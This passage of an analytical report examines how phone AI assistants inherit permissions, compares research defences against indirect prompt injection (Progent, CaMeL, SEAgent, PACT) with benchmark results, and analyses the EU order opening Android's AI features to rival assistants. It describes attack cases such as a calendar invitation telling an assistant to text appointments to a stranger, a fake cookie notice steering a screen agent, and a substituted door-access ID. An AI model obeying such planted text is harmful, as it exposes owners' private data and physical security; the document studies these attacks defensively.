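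Apple sets its risk ratings and default lock screen policies internally. It hasn't published a list of them or said what device information it considers or what level of risk triggers a confirmation. In its own example, Apple only asks developers to "assume" that deleting photos requires an unlocked device. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked whether an app action could declare its own risk level and whether Apple supported a record of what Siri had done. An Apple engineer referred the developer to a different forum.

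Google is no more precise, saying that a risky operation "may trigger" a confirmation. Without more detail, outsiders can't judge how much protection the confirmations provide. Some secrecy may be justified, though, because an attacker who knew the threshold for confirmation could look for actions just below it.

That protection depends on two numbers. Suppose an assistant asks for confirmation before a share q of the harmful actions its model chooses, and users approve a share a of those requests. The share of harmful actions that confirmations stop is then:

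q × (1 − a)

If the assistant asked about all of them and users approved 55%, as they did with the simplest version in Hossain's study, confirmations would stop 45%. If it asked about only half, they would stop 22.5%. With the most informative version, asking about half would stop 38%. These approval rates come from an experiment with another system, so the results are only illustrations. Apple and Google could measure how often their own assistants ask and how often users approve, but they have published neither figure.

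## Ways to grant narrower permissions

A narrower permission can stop an action even if the owner doesn't notice that something is wrong, because the assistant isn't permitted to carry it out, whereas a confirmation helps only if the owner notices. Inherited permissions tend to be very broad. On Android, for example, an app with permission to send text messages can send any words to any number until someone revokes the permission. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes the same all-or-nothing pattern in language-model agents generally, where an agent can use either everything a service offers or none of it.

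### What a grant can limit

The table compares an inherited permission with a hypothetical capability for one request, "Tell Mum I'll be late".

| Limit on | Inherited permission to send texts | Capability for "Tell Mum I'll be late" |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Sending texts, and usually reading them too | Sending a text |
| Recipient or object | Any number | The number saved for Mum in the owner's contacts |
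| Content | Any words | A message about being late, with no details from outside text |
| Source of the instruction | Anything that influences the model | The owner's request |
| Number of uses | Unlimited | One |
| Time | Until someone revokes it | Two minutes |
| Device state | Whatever the assistant's settings allow | Only while the phone is unlocked |

Ordinary software could check most of these limits. Before sending the message, it would test whether:

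recipient = Mum ∧ sources(message) ⊆ {owner} ∧ uses = 0 ∧ t ≤ t₀ + 2 minutes

Here ∧ means "and", t is the current time and t₀ is the time of the request. The condition on sources requires that no details in the message come from anyone but the owner. This condition is the hardest to check, because the software has to trace where the model's words came from.

Researchers have proposed several of these limits separately. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues object that web services typically grant permission to transfer money in general, when the user's task might require only a transfer of $100 to Bob. *AGATE* (2026) includes "consumable" authorisation, which an agent can use up. Siu and colleagues treat the source of an instruction as one of four things to check, along with whether the user authorised the task, whether the action serves it, and whether private information stays where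 it belongs. They argue that without all four checks, a defence can't always distinguish an attack from a legitimate request in the same words.

The capability for Mum would also block useful messages such as "Train's held up, should be with you about 7.40", because news of the delay came from the rail company's notice. The grant could instead let outside text supply details while still fixing the recipient. A stranger might then get something false or private into the message, but only Mum would receive it.

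Few owners would set seven limits before sending a text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent's task has no developer to write its access rules, only a user who may know little about security. The proposals therefore differ mainly in what they use to write the permission grant.

### Permission from a gesture

User-driven access control infers permission from actions the owner already takes while using an app. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed it for operating systems in 2012, and *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) cites their work. The operating system supplies certain buttons, such as a camera button in a chat app. Pressing that button shows that the person wants a photo, so the system lets the app use the camera at that moment without a separate prompt.

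For a text message, the owner could choose Mum from the system's contact list and press the system's send button. This would produce almost exactly the capability in the table, but it would remove most of the reason for having an assistant. With a voice assistant, the spoken request has to replace the button. A fixed routine could recognise "Mum" and create the grant before the model read anything else. This would work less well for "Let them know I'm late", which doesn't name the recipient.

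If an assistant can use screen automation to press the send button, a press no longer shows what the owner wants. The operating system would have to accept only presses from a finger, not those from the assistant's virtual touchscreen. Apps would also have to use the system's buttons instead of their own.

### Rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write permissions as rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing texts only to Mum's number. At first the model receives only the user's request and a list of the available tools, so no outsider can influence it. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call they don't allow.

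An agent often finds out during a task what it has to do next, so the rules may have to change. After a tool call, a model first decides whether they might need changing, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, it reads the result and proposes new rules. An SMT solver, a program that settles certain logical questions with certainty, then compares the new rules P′ with the old rules P. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when:

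A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

Suppose the owner says "Tell Mum I'll be late", and the calendar contains both dinner at Mum's and a stranger's invitation with an instruction to text the week's appointments to another number. Progent's rules might let the assistant read the calendar and text only Mum. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, Progent blocks the text. The invitation might also lead the model that maintains the rules to propose adding the stranger's number, but the solver would detect that this expands the assistant's permissions. The owner would then have to approve the unfamiliar number, which should look odd because they only asked to text Mum.

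Progent might not keep the appointments out of the message to Mum. It checks the names and arguments of tool calls but doesn't track where the arguments came from (*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, 2026).

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, calendar, bank and Slack accounts. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On ASB, another benchmark, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo expanded permissions, so an owner would have few expansions to approve.

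In the main tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The attack rate was still low, but because every expansion was approved, the solver's guarantee contributed little to that result. Most of the protection came from a model that usually wrote sensible rules. The initial rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

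Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because these attacks need no permissions beyond those the task requires. An email with a false restaurant number could similarly get past Progent if the rules let the assistant call any number it found.

### Planning before reading

Progent lets the model that chooses the actions read the stranger's invitation. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the invitation away from that model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and queries the quarantined model for specific information.

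For "Tell Mum I'll be late", the program might be:

```
mum = find_contact("Mum")
arrival = ask_reader("When will I arrive?", calendar_and_texts, Time)
send_text(mum, "Running late, should be there about " + arrival)
```

The quarantined model reads the stranger's invitation along with everything else. Even if it follows the instruction in it, it can return only a time, because the program accepts nothing else. The stranger could make Mum expect the owner at the wrong hour, but couldn't add a second message or change the recipient. CaMeL could therefore send the message about the train with less risk than Progent.

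CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy can use these records to block a tool call before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program, so the assistant can reject or repair an unsafe plan before running any of it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) also checks an agent's code before it runs, using the rules of a programming language.

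The privileged model has to plan without seeing the data its plan will handle. If an owner says "Do what the school's email asks", the model can't write the program, because the steps are in the email. A looser design could let the email add steps, but then anyone impersonating the school could add steps too.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to systems of several agents, like the one in which a calendar entry got Gemini to open windows. Each agent's planner receives instructions that contain no untrusted text. If Gemini had worked this way, the calendar entry should not have been able to add a command to open the windows. Untrusted text can still influence which of the planned steps an agent takes. The researchers call this branch steering.

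Branch steering is a greater problem for agents that operate apps through the screen, because they normally look at it before every tap. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes steps in advance for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

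In one attack, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent's plan included dealing with cookie notices, so it clicked the advertisement and reached the attacker's website. A policy about tool arguments doesn't help much against this attack, because the argument of a click is a position on the screen.

### Tracking where text goes

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, uses mandatory access control, in which individual programs cannot override system-wide rules. It labels every tool by what the tool does, how sensitive that action is, and whether the output is private or trustworthy. As an agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of the information passing between the agent's tools. One rule blocks any path from an unfiltered external source to an action of moderate or high sensitivity. SEAgent allows anything that no rule covers, whereas Progent blocks it.

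SEAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero. On API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tasks, it wrongly blocked two tasks, which were 5.1% of those that used more than two tools. It wrongly blocked none of the tasks that used one or two. Both errors occurred after an agent had read Wikipedia, which SEAgent had labelled as unfiltered.

Though few, those errors matter for a phone assistant. If SEAgent treated the calendar as an unfiltered source and texting as a sensitive action, the assistant couldn't check the calendar for the time of dinner and then text Mum. API-Bank may have produced few false alarms because few of its tasks combined untrusted text with a sensitive action.

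Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, argue that such rules shouldn't treat a tool call as a single unit. A web page may supply the body of an email, for example, without being allowed to choose the recipient. Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command or content. Each role requires a minimum level of trust, and PACT checks every value v against it:

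τ(v) ≥ τ_min

Here τ(v) is the trust level of the value and τ_min is the level its role requires. When an agent combines several values, the result gets the lowest trust level among them, so summarizing outside text doesn't make it trusted. PACT would let the rail company's notice affect the content of the assistant's message to Mum, but not who receives the message.

PACT allowed all nine legitimate actions and blocked all eight attacks in 17 constructed scenarios, where the researchers supplied the correct origin of every value. Fan and colleagues' version of CaMeL also blocked every attack, but allowed only three of the legitimate actions. The comparison may be unfair to CaMeL, because this version judged each call as a whole, whereas CaMeL's policies can inspect the origins of individual arguments, according to Nikolaou and colleagues.

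Fan and colleagues then ran PACT on AgentDojo, where software had to work out the roles and origins itself. On the three strongest of the five models they tested, both PACT and CaMeL blocked every attack:

| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | With CaMeL | With PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

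Agents evidently complete more ordinary tasks with PACT than with this version of CaMeL. The test is weaker evidence on security, since only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded against the undefended agents. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may complete more tasks under either defence.

PACT's main weakness is that software has to identify the origins. On 20 real tools, it assigned the correct role 87.1% of the time and the correct origin 77.4% of the time. In a separate controlled test, PACT blocked all attacks when it tracked origins from one step to the next, but only 80% when it didn't. PACT also doesn't address harmful text in a message body, or an attack that gets the model to choose a dangerous tool whose arguments are all trusted.

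An assistant's maker could add some of these checks outside the model without changing it, but such checks can't detect how the model turned a stranger's words into an argument in a tool call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* leaves open whether they can reliably trace an argument's origin. *AGATE* found that rewording can defeat checks that compare content, and that legitimate reuse of text causes difficulties.

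*ROPE* (2026) reduces checking. A model reads only trusted input and decides which origins are acceptable for each sensitive argument in a task. Ordinary software then enforces those rules whenever the agent tries to change something, but lets the agent read freely.

### When outside text must supply the recipient

All of these defences work less well for a request like "Send my arrival time to whoever organised this meeting". The owner hasn't named the recipient, and the organiser's address is in an invitation that somebody else wrote. If the assistant can never take a recipient from outside text, it can't do what the owner asked, but allowing it to do so may let an attacker substitute another address.

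Ji and colleagues tested a similar request on CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The homeowner asked the agent to let their daughter in, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access to the door. But an attacker had added text with a different ID, and the quarantined model returned that one, so CaMeL gave the attacker access.

Ji and colleagues don't mention a policy restricting where the ID could come from. Such a policy could have kept the attacker out, but it would also have kept out the daughter. Two examples in *CaMeLoT* show the same conflict. A program that finds Bob's email address in a channel's messages and sends him the time of a meeting would break a rule against sending direct messages to untrusted recipients.

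With Progent, the initial rules might allow the assistant to read the invitation but not to message anyone. Adding the organiser's address as a recipient would expand the assistant's permissions, so the owner would have to approve it. Asking for confirmation is reasonable here because the owner's request left the recipient open. SEAgent could also prompt the owner if its rule for this path were set to "ask" instead of "deny".

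PACT has a more precise option, a certificate from a trusted procedure that lets a value fill one role, but no others, despite its origin. The value keeps its record of where it came from. A phone's calendar could certify the address in an invitation's organiser field, for example, and ignore any address in the description. Fan and colleagues define the certificates but don't test this use of them.

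The calendar would still have to establish that the organiser field was genuine. The right recipient could also be a stranger who organised the meeting. The safest arrangement would probably take the address from the organiser field, limit the message to the arrival time, let the grant work only once, and show the owner the full address for confirmation before sending. If the organiser were an attacker, they would learn when the owner planned to arrive but nothing else from the calendar. That could still be dangerous for someone avoiding a former partner, so the confirmation is worth keeping.

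### How much to leave to the owner

Sometimes only the owner has the necessary information. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone emailing to ask for the details of a family reunion. An agent can't necessarily tell from the email whether the sender is a relative.

Janus is a system for comparing ways to involve users in permission decisions. Brigham and colleagues used it to test six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that help from a model could reduce users' effort. No design was best in every situation, and the results depended on user behaviour such as permission fatigue. Because the users were simulated, the study is better evidence of how the designs interact with particular habits than of how common those habits are.

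A system can ask its owner fewer questions by turning an answer into a lasting rule. Janus includes an assistant that does this, but according to Yan, its evaluation showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. SEAgent has a similar option, "Always allow this pattern". An owner who chose it after messaging one meeting's organiser might also be allowing messages to the organisers of future meetings, even if they are strangers.

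Software can also predict the owner's answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly predicted 85.1% of people's decisions about sharing data, and 94.4% of those where it was highly confident. It was right 66.9% of the time when it had none of a person's earlier decisions, and considerably more often when it had between one and four. Such predictions could spare owners some routine questions. But an error rate of about one in seven would be too high for sending private messages, and even the highly confident predictions were wrong about one time in 18.

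### What each approach costs

| Approach | Attacks that succeeded in tests | Ordinary tasks lost | Questions for the owner | Changes required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-driven access control | No figures for language-model agents | Requests that don't name a recipient or object | None beyond the gesture | Apps adopt the system's buttons |
| Progent | 1.0% on AgentDojo; 3.9% on ASB | Few | For expansions, 6% of rule changes | A check between the model and its tools |
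| CaMeL | None on AgentDojo in Fan and colleagues' version | 36–48% of those completed without it | None in that test | A new design for the assistant, and policies for its tools |
| SEAgent | None on AgentDojo | Up to 5.1% wrongly blocked on API-Bank | Depends on the rules | Labels for every tool |
| PACT | None on AgentDojo with the three strongest models | 9–22% of those completed without it | None in that test | A role for every argument, and tracking of origins |

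The attack rates can't be used to rank the defences because the tests used different models and set-ups. Even without a defence, about 40% of attacks succeeded in the AgentDojo tests by Shi and by Ji, but at most 11% did in Fan's tests with the three strongest models.

None of these figures comes from a phone assistant. Progent, SEAgent and PACT were tested mainly on general agent benchmarks, and Foerster's version of CaMeL on desktop tasks. PACT also ran for a week with 15 tools, where it blocked all 13 observed attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. Some of PACT's constructed scenarios involved smart home tools, which is closer to what device assistants do, but the researchers labelled those scenarios by hand.

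*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) presents AgentSentry, which restricts an agent operating mobile apps to permissions for the user's current task. In a demonstration, it blocked malicious instructions without interfering with the task, but this doesn't show how often it would make mistakes. *AOHP* (2026) describes a mobile operating system that tracks sensitive data across files, app screens and requests for approval. This could catch information that passes through several apps, which a check inside one assistant might miss.

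These methods would be easier to apply to app actions than to screen automation. An app action has a name and separate arguments, so a rule can treat a message's recipient and its wording separately. Apple could define each argument's role in its schemas so that developers wouldn't each have to invent one. Similarly, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* says that rules written for well-defined tools don't suit many agents that operate phones, browsers and computers.

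### What to do when the assistant changes

A company replacing a device assistant has to decide what happens to the permissions the device's owner granted to the old one. Google and Amazon largely carried them over. No published study seems to have compared this with the alternatives, so any comparison has to rely on reasoning and evidence about other systems.

| Option | Main advantage | Main disadvantage | Basis |
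|---|---|---|---|
| Carry everything over | Existing requests work immediately | The model gets permissions meant for a fixed list of commands | Existing practice; no comparison with the alternatives |
| Reset everything | The owner decides about the new assistant | Calls and messages may fail, and many prompts arrive together | Reasoning, supported by research on repeated approvals |
| Carry over reading and low-risk actions, and ask again about the rest | Most everyday requests work, with fewer prompts | Reading can also be risky | Reasoning, supported by research on attacks |
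| Carry over the old uses, and ask about new ones | "Call Mum" works without opening the whole message history to the model | The company has to build and enforce narrower grants | Reasoning from the proposals for capabilities and task rules |

Even if only the permission to read carries over, text written by a stranger can still reach the model. SafeBreach's fake message from a manager showed that an attacker may need little more than that. Asking the user again only about permission to send would not prevent such an attack.

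A better approach would separate existing uses of read access from new ones. The assistant could still read a new message aloud without asking. Before it first added a detail from another message to a text, it could ask the owner whether it may use messages and calendar entries to fill in texts that the owner requests. If the owner agreed, the assistant still could not use those sources to choose the recipient.

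The owner also has to be able to change a permission decision later. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems, along with five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users keep control over their earlier choices, but few of the research systems let users edit or revoke a permission. The proposals with the most precise grants may therefore still lack a way to change them, which a replacement assistant needs.

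Old permissions could also remain as an outer limit, with a narrower grant for each request. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keeping the limits when the agent changes its plan. Progent can already combine permanent rules with rules for a single task, and the task rules can't permit anything the permanent ones forbid. An assistant that worked this way could keep its inherited permission to send texts, but "Tell Mum I'll be late" would authorise only one message to Mum.

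This would make the choice made when the assistant is replaced much less important, because an inherited permission would no longer be enough to send a message. Google or Apple could build it into the assistant without changing the phone's existing permissions, but the owner would again depend on the company's software to enforce the limit.

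## Giving rival assistants the same access in the European Union

Narrower grants would limit what an assistant can do with its permissions. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has instead been working on which companies' assistants can get those permissions. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google to open 11 Android features used by Gemini to other companies' AI services, free of charge and on every manufacturer's Android devices. Google has challenged the order in court.

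The order is based on Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, a law that places extra duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must let other companies' products use the same system features as its own. Google has had this duty for Android since March 2024, and the July decision sets out what this duty requires for AI assistants. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the decision is binding, but the proceedings did not assess whether Google had broken the law and can't lead to a fine.

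The European Commission's main concern is competition. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and an assistant they install themselves can't use many of the features that make Gemini attractive. Even an excellent language model is of limited use as a phone assistant if its user can't wake it by voice and it can't send a message.

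### The 11 features

The Commission divides the features into four groups: invocation (ways to start an assistant), context (the information it can use), actions (what it can do) and resources (the computing power it can draw on).

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant could do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open over the current app and receive data about what is on the screen | No |
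| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own wake phrase, even when the screen is off | No |
| Context | Centralised access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen, location and other signals to make suggestions without being asked | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
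| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Call app actions, including those in Gmail, Calendar, Messages and Phone | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate apps through their screens in the background | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change the phone's settings and control media | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use models already on the phone, such as Google's Gemini Nano | No |
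| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the owner does something else | No |

*Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) gives ChatGPT as an example of an assistant that could benefit. An owner who prefers ChatGPT could wake it by voice while driving and say "Tell Mum I'll be late." It could then find the dinner in the calendar, write the message, and have Google's Messages app send it.

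The six features in the context and actions groups amount to permissions over apps and personal data. The two invocation features are close to permissions, since a long press passes on screen data and a wake phrase requires the microphone. The resources group mostly provides computing power. But background execution affects when an assistant can use its other permissions, and people in the 2015 Android field study objected more often to permissions that apps used out of sight.

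App developers keep some control over stored data and app actions because they choose what data to share and which functions to declare. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. Several other assistants may therefore operate an app whose developer already doesn't want Gemini to do so.

### Certification for the restricted features

Google may set entry conditions for the five features marked "Yes" in the table. The European Commission describes this as an exception for sensitive features. The conditions can concern only privacy, security and system integrity, and they must be objective and treat applicants equally. Both Google and independent certifiers will assess assistants.

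Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the order, describes the requirements for assistants in more detail. It lists 12 features because it divides them differently. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks of software that acts for its user. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered vulnerabilities and have procedures for assessing the assistant's resilience. The assistant also needs "advanced reasoning capabilities" so that it can act on what the user wants.

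A command-based assistant would presumably fail that last condition, even though text in an email can't influence which command it runs. Its maker might have to use the separate application process that the Commission provides for services without AI.

It is also surprising that ambient data isn't restricted. A live view of the screen can show an assistant the owner's private messages and text from strangers. If the assistant can also open web addresses, it meets all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta", yet it doesn't need any certification. Rivals must follow the same rules as Google on consent and on making the owner aware of the access. The Commission may have thought these rules were enough because ordinary apps can already ask to use the microphone and camera, but asking the owner for permission doesn't stop a stranger's text from reaching the model.

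The order sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Google publishes draft certification terms for consultation |
| 1 May 2027 | Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications |
| Four weeks after each application | The certifier finishes its assessment |
| 1 August 2027 | Google implements the measures, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Several assistants can listen for their own wake phrases at once, in Android 19 |

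A developer that applied on the first day could therefore have its assistant certified two months before the main deadline. In early December 2026, even Google's draft terms were not yet due, so developers knew the broad conditions but not the tests they would have to pass.

### Google's security objection

Google argues in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that AI assistants can already use Android's capabilities safely, with phone makers helping to vet them. It says the order would give outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions" without that vetting.

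Google's point about vetting applies to assistants that phone makers preload, while the Commission is mainly concerned with assistants that owners install themselves, which can't get the same privileged permissions. Google is right that a manufacturer's review is a safeguard, but requiring it means a new company has to persuade manufacturers to preload its assistant before owners can choose it with full access.

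Google's objection also doesn't account for the certification, which could replace the manufacturer's review for the five restricted features. The objection is stronger for ambient data, where Google can't require a certificate. The best public evidence of the danger comes from the attacks on Gemini, which show that the permissions are dangerous for any model-based assistant to have, including one from a large company with a good security team. The attacks don't show that rival assistants would be less safe, though a small developer might well have fewer people to find and fix such flaws.

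Apple (2026) also objected to the draft measures in May, warning of "unjustifiable privacy and security risks", including accidental recording by assistants waiting for a wake phrase. Apple has an obvious interest, since the Commission had already issued a similar decision about the iPhone. It also wrote before the Commission published the final order with its certification scheme.

The think tank ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) raises a different objection to the draft, arguing that AI services are a separate market from Android, the product the Commission had designated under the Act. By contrast, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, calls the draft "substantive and well-targeted" because it covers the access points an assistant needs to work properly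 on Android.

The Commission has responded to Google's privacy concerns by saying that owners will decide which assistants to use and which features each one can access. It adds that EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies, and that Google may take security measures if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Giving owners this choice is useful for deciding between companies, but it offers little protection against indirect prompt injection, because an owner who completely trusts an assistant's maker can still receive a malicious invitation.

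### How much discretion Google gets back

Wolters Kluwer objects that the certification scheme puts Google in charge of admitting its own competitors. Google can certify assistants itself or approve the bodies that do. It can revoke certificates, and it appoints the body that hears appeals. The five restricted features are roughly the ones a rival most needs to match Gemini.

Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant from these features if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm. The order doesn't define how strong that evidence has to be. Being able to cut off a harmful assistant quickly is useful, particularly if an attack is spreading, but Google would be using this power against competitors. The wording seems aimed at misconduct, and it is unclear whether an unfixed vulnerability would count. Google took almost three months to confirm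 a fix for SafeBreach's notification attacks, and a rival with a similar flaw might not get as long.

The scheme also looks inconsistent with the Commission's 2025 decision on Apple, which concerned connecting devices such as headphones and watches to iPhones. The Commission wrote that choosing who benefits from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It also said that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity, data protection and system integrity as reasons for refusing access, and had accepted only system integrity.

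Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission now sees AI agents as a different kind of risk from connected devices. That would be sensible, because an agent, unlike a pair of headphones, can read a stranger's email and then decide whether to send a message. But an assistant tricked into texting out its owner's calendar harms the owner's privacy while leaving Android intact. If integrity means only that the system keeps working as designed, it is legally hard to justify a certificate on the ground of indirect prompt injection. A broader meaning would permit the certificate but would also give gatekeepers more reasons to keep competitors out.

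### Measuring whether an assistant is hardened

It is easy to test whether a rival assistant can call a particular Android function, because the call either works or fails. Wolters Kluwer points out that no comparable test exists for whether an assistant is "adequately hardened". Someone has to judge each assistant, which is slower and less consistent.

The AgentDojo results support this criticism, since they varied widely with the models and the set-up. A certifier could use a fixed set of attacks and require an assistant to resist, say, 99% of them. That would be objective, but developers could train their models against the set. Passing would also prove little about attacks outside the set, as Yair's second round against Gemini showed. Hiring people to look for new attacks would be more realistic, but the result would depend on who looked and for how long, and the whole assessment has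 to fit into four weeks.

Some conditions would be easier to check if they applied to the software around the model. A certifier could test whether an assistant can complete a purchase without confirmation, or text a number that the device's owner hasn't chosen. Such limits would resemble the proposals for narrower grants, and the test results wouldn't depend on how the model responded to a malicious email. Under the conditions that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Google could propose limits like these in February.

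The Commission may also find Google's compliance harder to check. The April draft often required Google to provide specific APIs, documented sets of calls that outside developers can test. The final order more often describes the result rivals should get. This gives Google more freedom to choose a good design, but the Commission has to compare how Gemini and its rivals behave.

Outsiders will also see less of the process. The draft required Google to supply a publishable version of each monthly or other progress report when that report was due. Under the final order, Google must do this for the last report on each feature, but for the others only if the Commission asks. Wolters Kluwer thinks this wastes a chance for rival developers to help by spotting problems early.

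### The appeal

On 29 September Google confirmed that it had appealed to the EU's General Court against both July decisions, one on Android and one on sharing search data. According to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, Google argues that the orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google also argues Android is already open to other services.

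The "irreversible harm" in that headline comes from Google's complaint about search data. Sood reports that Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, was talking about rivals receiving people's searches on medical and relationship problems. That may be a serious concern, but it doesn't directly affect whether another assistant should be able to send a text from an Android phone.

An appeal to the General Court doesn't automatically suspend a decision. Google has asked for provisional measures, but The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) links that request to the search order. No ruling on the Android case seems to have appeared by early December. Unless the court suspends the Android decision, Google must follow its timetable while the case continues.

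### What equal access does to the size of a grant

The order extends Gemini's level of access to other assistants. If Gemini can send any text to any number, a certified rival should be able to as well. Certification limits which assistants may hold such a permission, but equal access does not by itself narrow what any assistant may do.

More assistants could also hold broad permissions on the same phone. Android's assistant role belongs to one app at a time, and Beebom reported at the draft stage that only the default assistant could get the permission to search apps' stored data. Under the final order, Google can't make access depend on being the default. If n assistants read the same malicious text and each has a probability p of following it, the probability that at least one does is:

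1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 2% chance of working on each assistant, it has about a 6% chance of working on at least one of three. This assumes that the assistants fail independently, which is doubtful because an attack that works on one model may be more likely to work on another. An owner who asks only one assistant about the calendar also wouldn't face the extra risk. But context-aware intelligence lets assistants read without a request, so an attack would no longer depend on the owner making one.

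Google could in principle treat all assistants equally by reducing Gemini's access. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) describes a scenario in which Google withdraws or severely cuts Gemini's system-level access in the EU, leaving device owners there without a deeply integrated assistant. That would reduce the permissions granted to assistants, but it would block useful requests as well as dangerous ones.

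A better possibility is that Google moves more of the limits into Android. Many of Gemini's limits, such as asking before it buys something, currently depend on Google's own assistant software, and Google can't rely on a competitor's software to behave the same way. Google could leave the matter to the certifiers, or it could have Android enforce limits on every assistant, including Gemini. For example, Android could give an assistant permission to send only one message to one person. The order leaves the technical design to Google, so it seems to allow enforcement by Android as long as rivals don't face extra obstacles. The European Commission doesn't list this among the measures Google must take.

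Users would at least have decided recently to give a rival assistant its permissions. Someone who installs a new assistant and lets it read their messages knows that they are dealing with a language model, which people who set up Google Assistant in 2019 did not. That advantage may not last, because developers often replace their models. The Commission's account leaves open whether an assistant needs a new assessment when that happens. If it doesn't, a certificate issued for one model will carry over to the next, along with the owner's consent.
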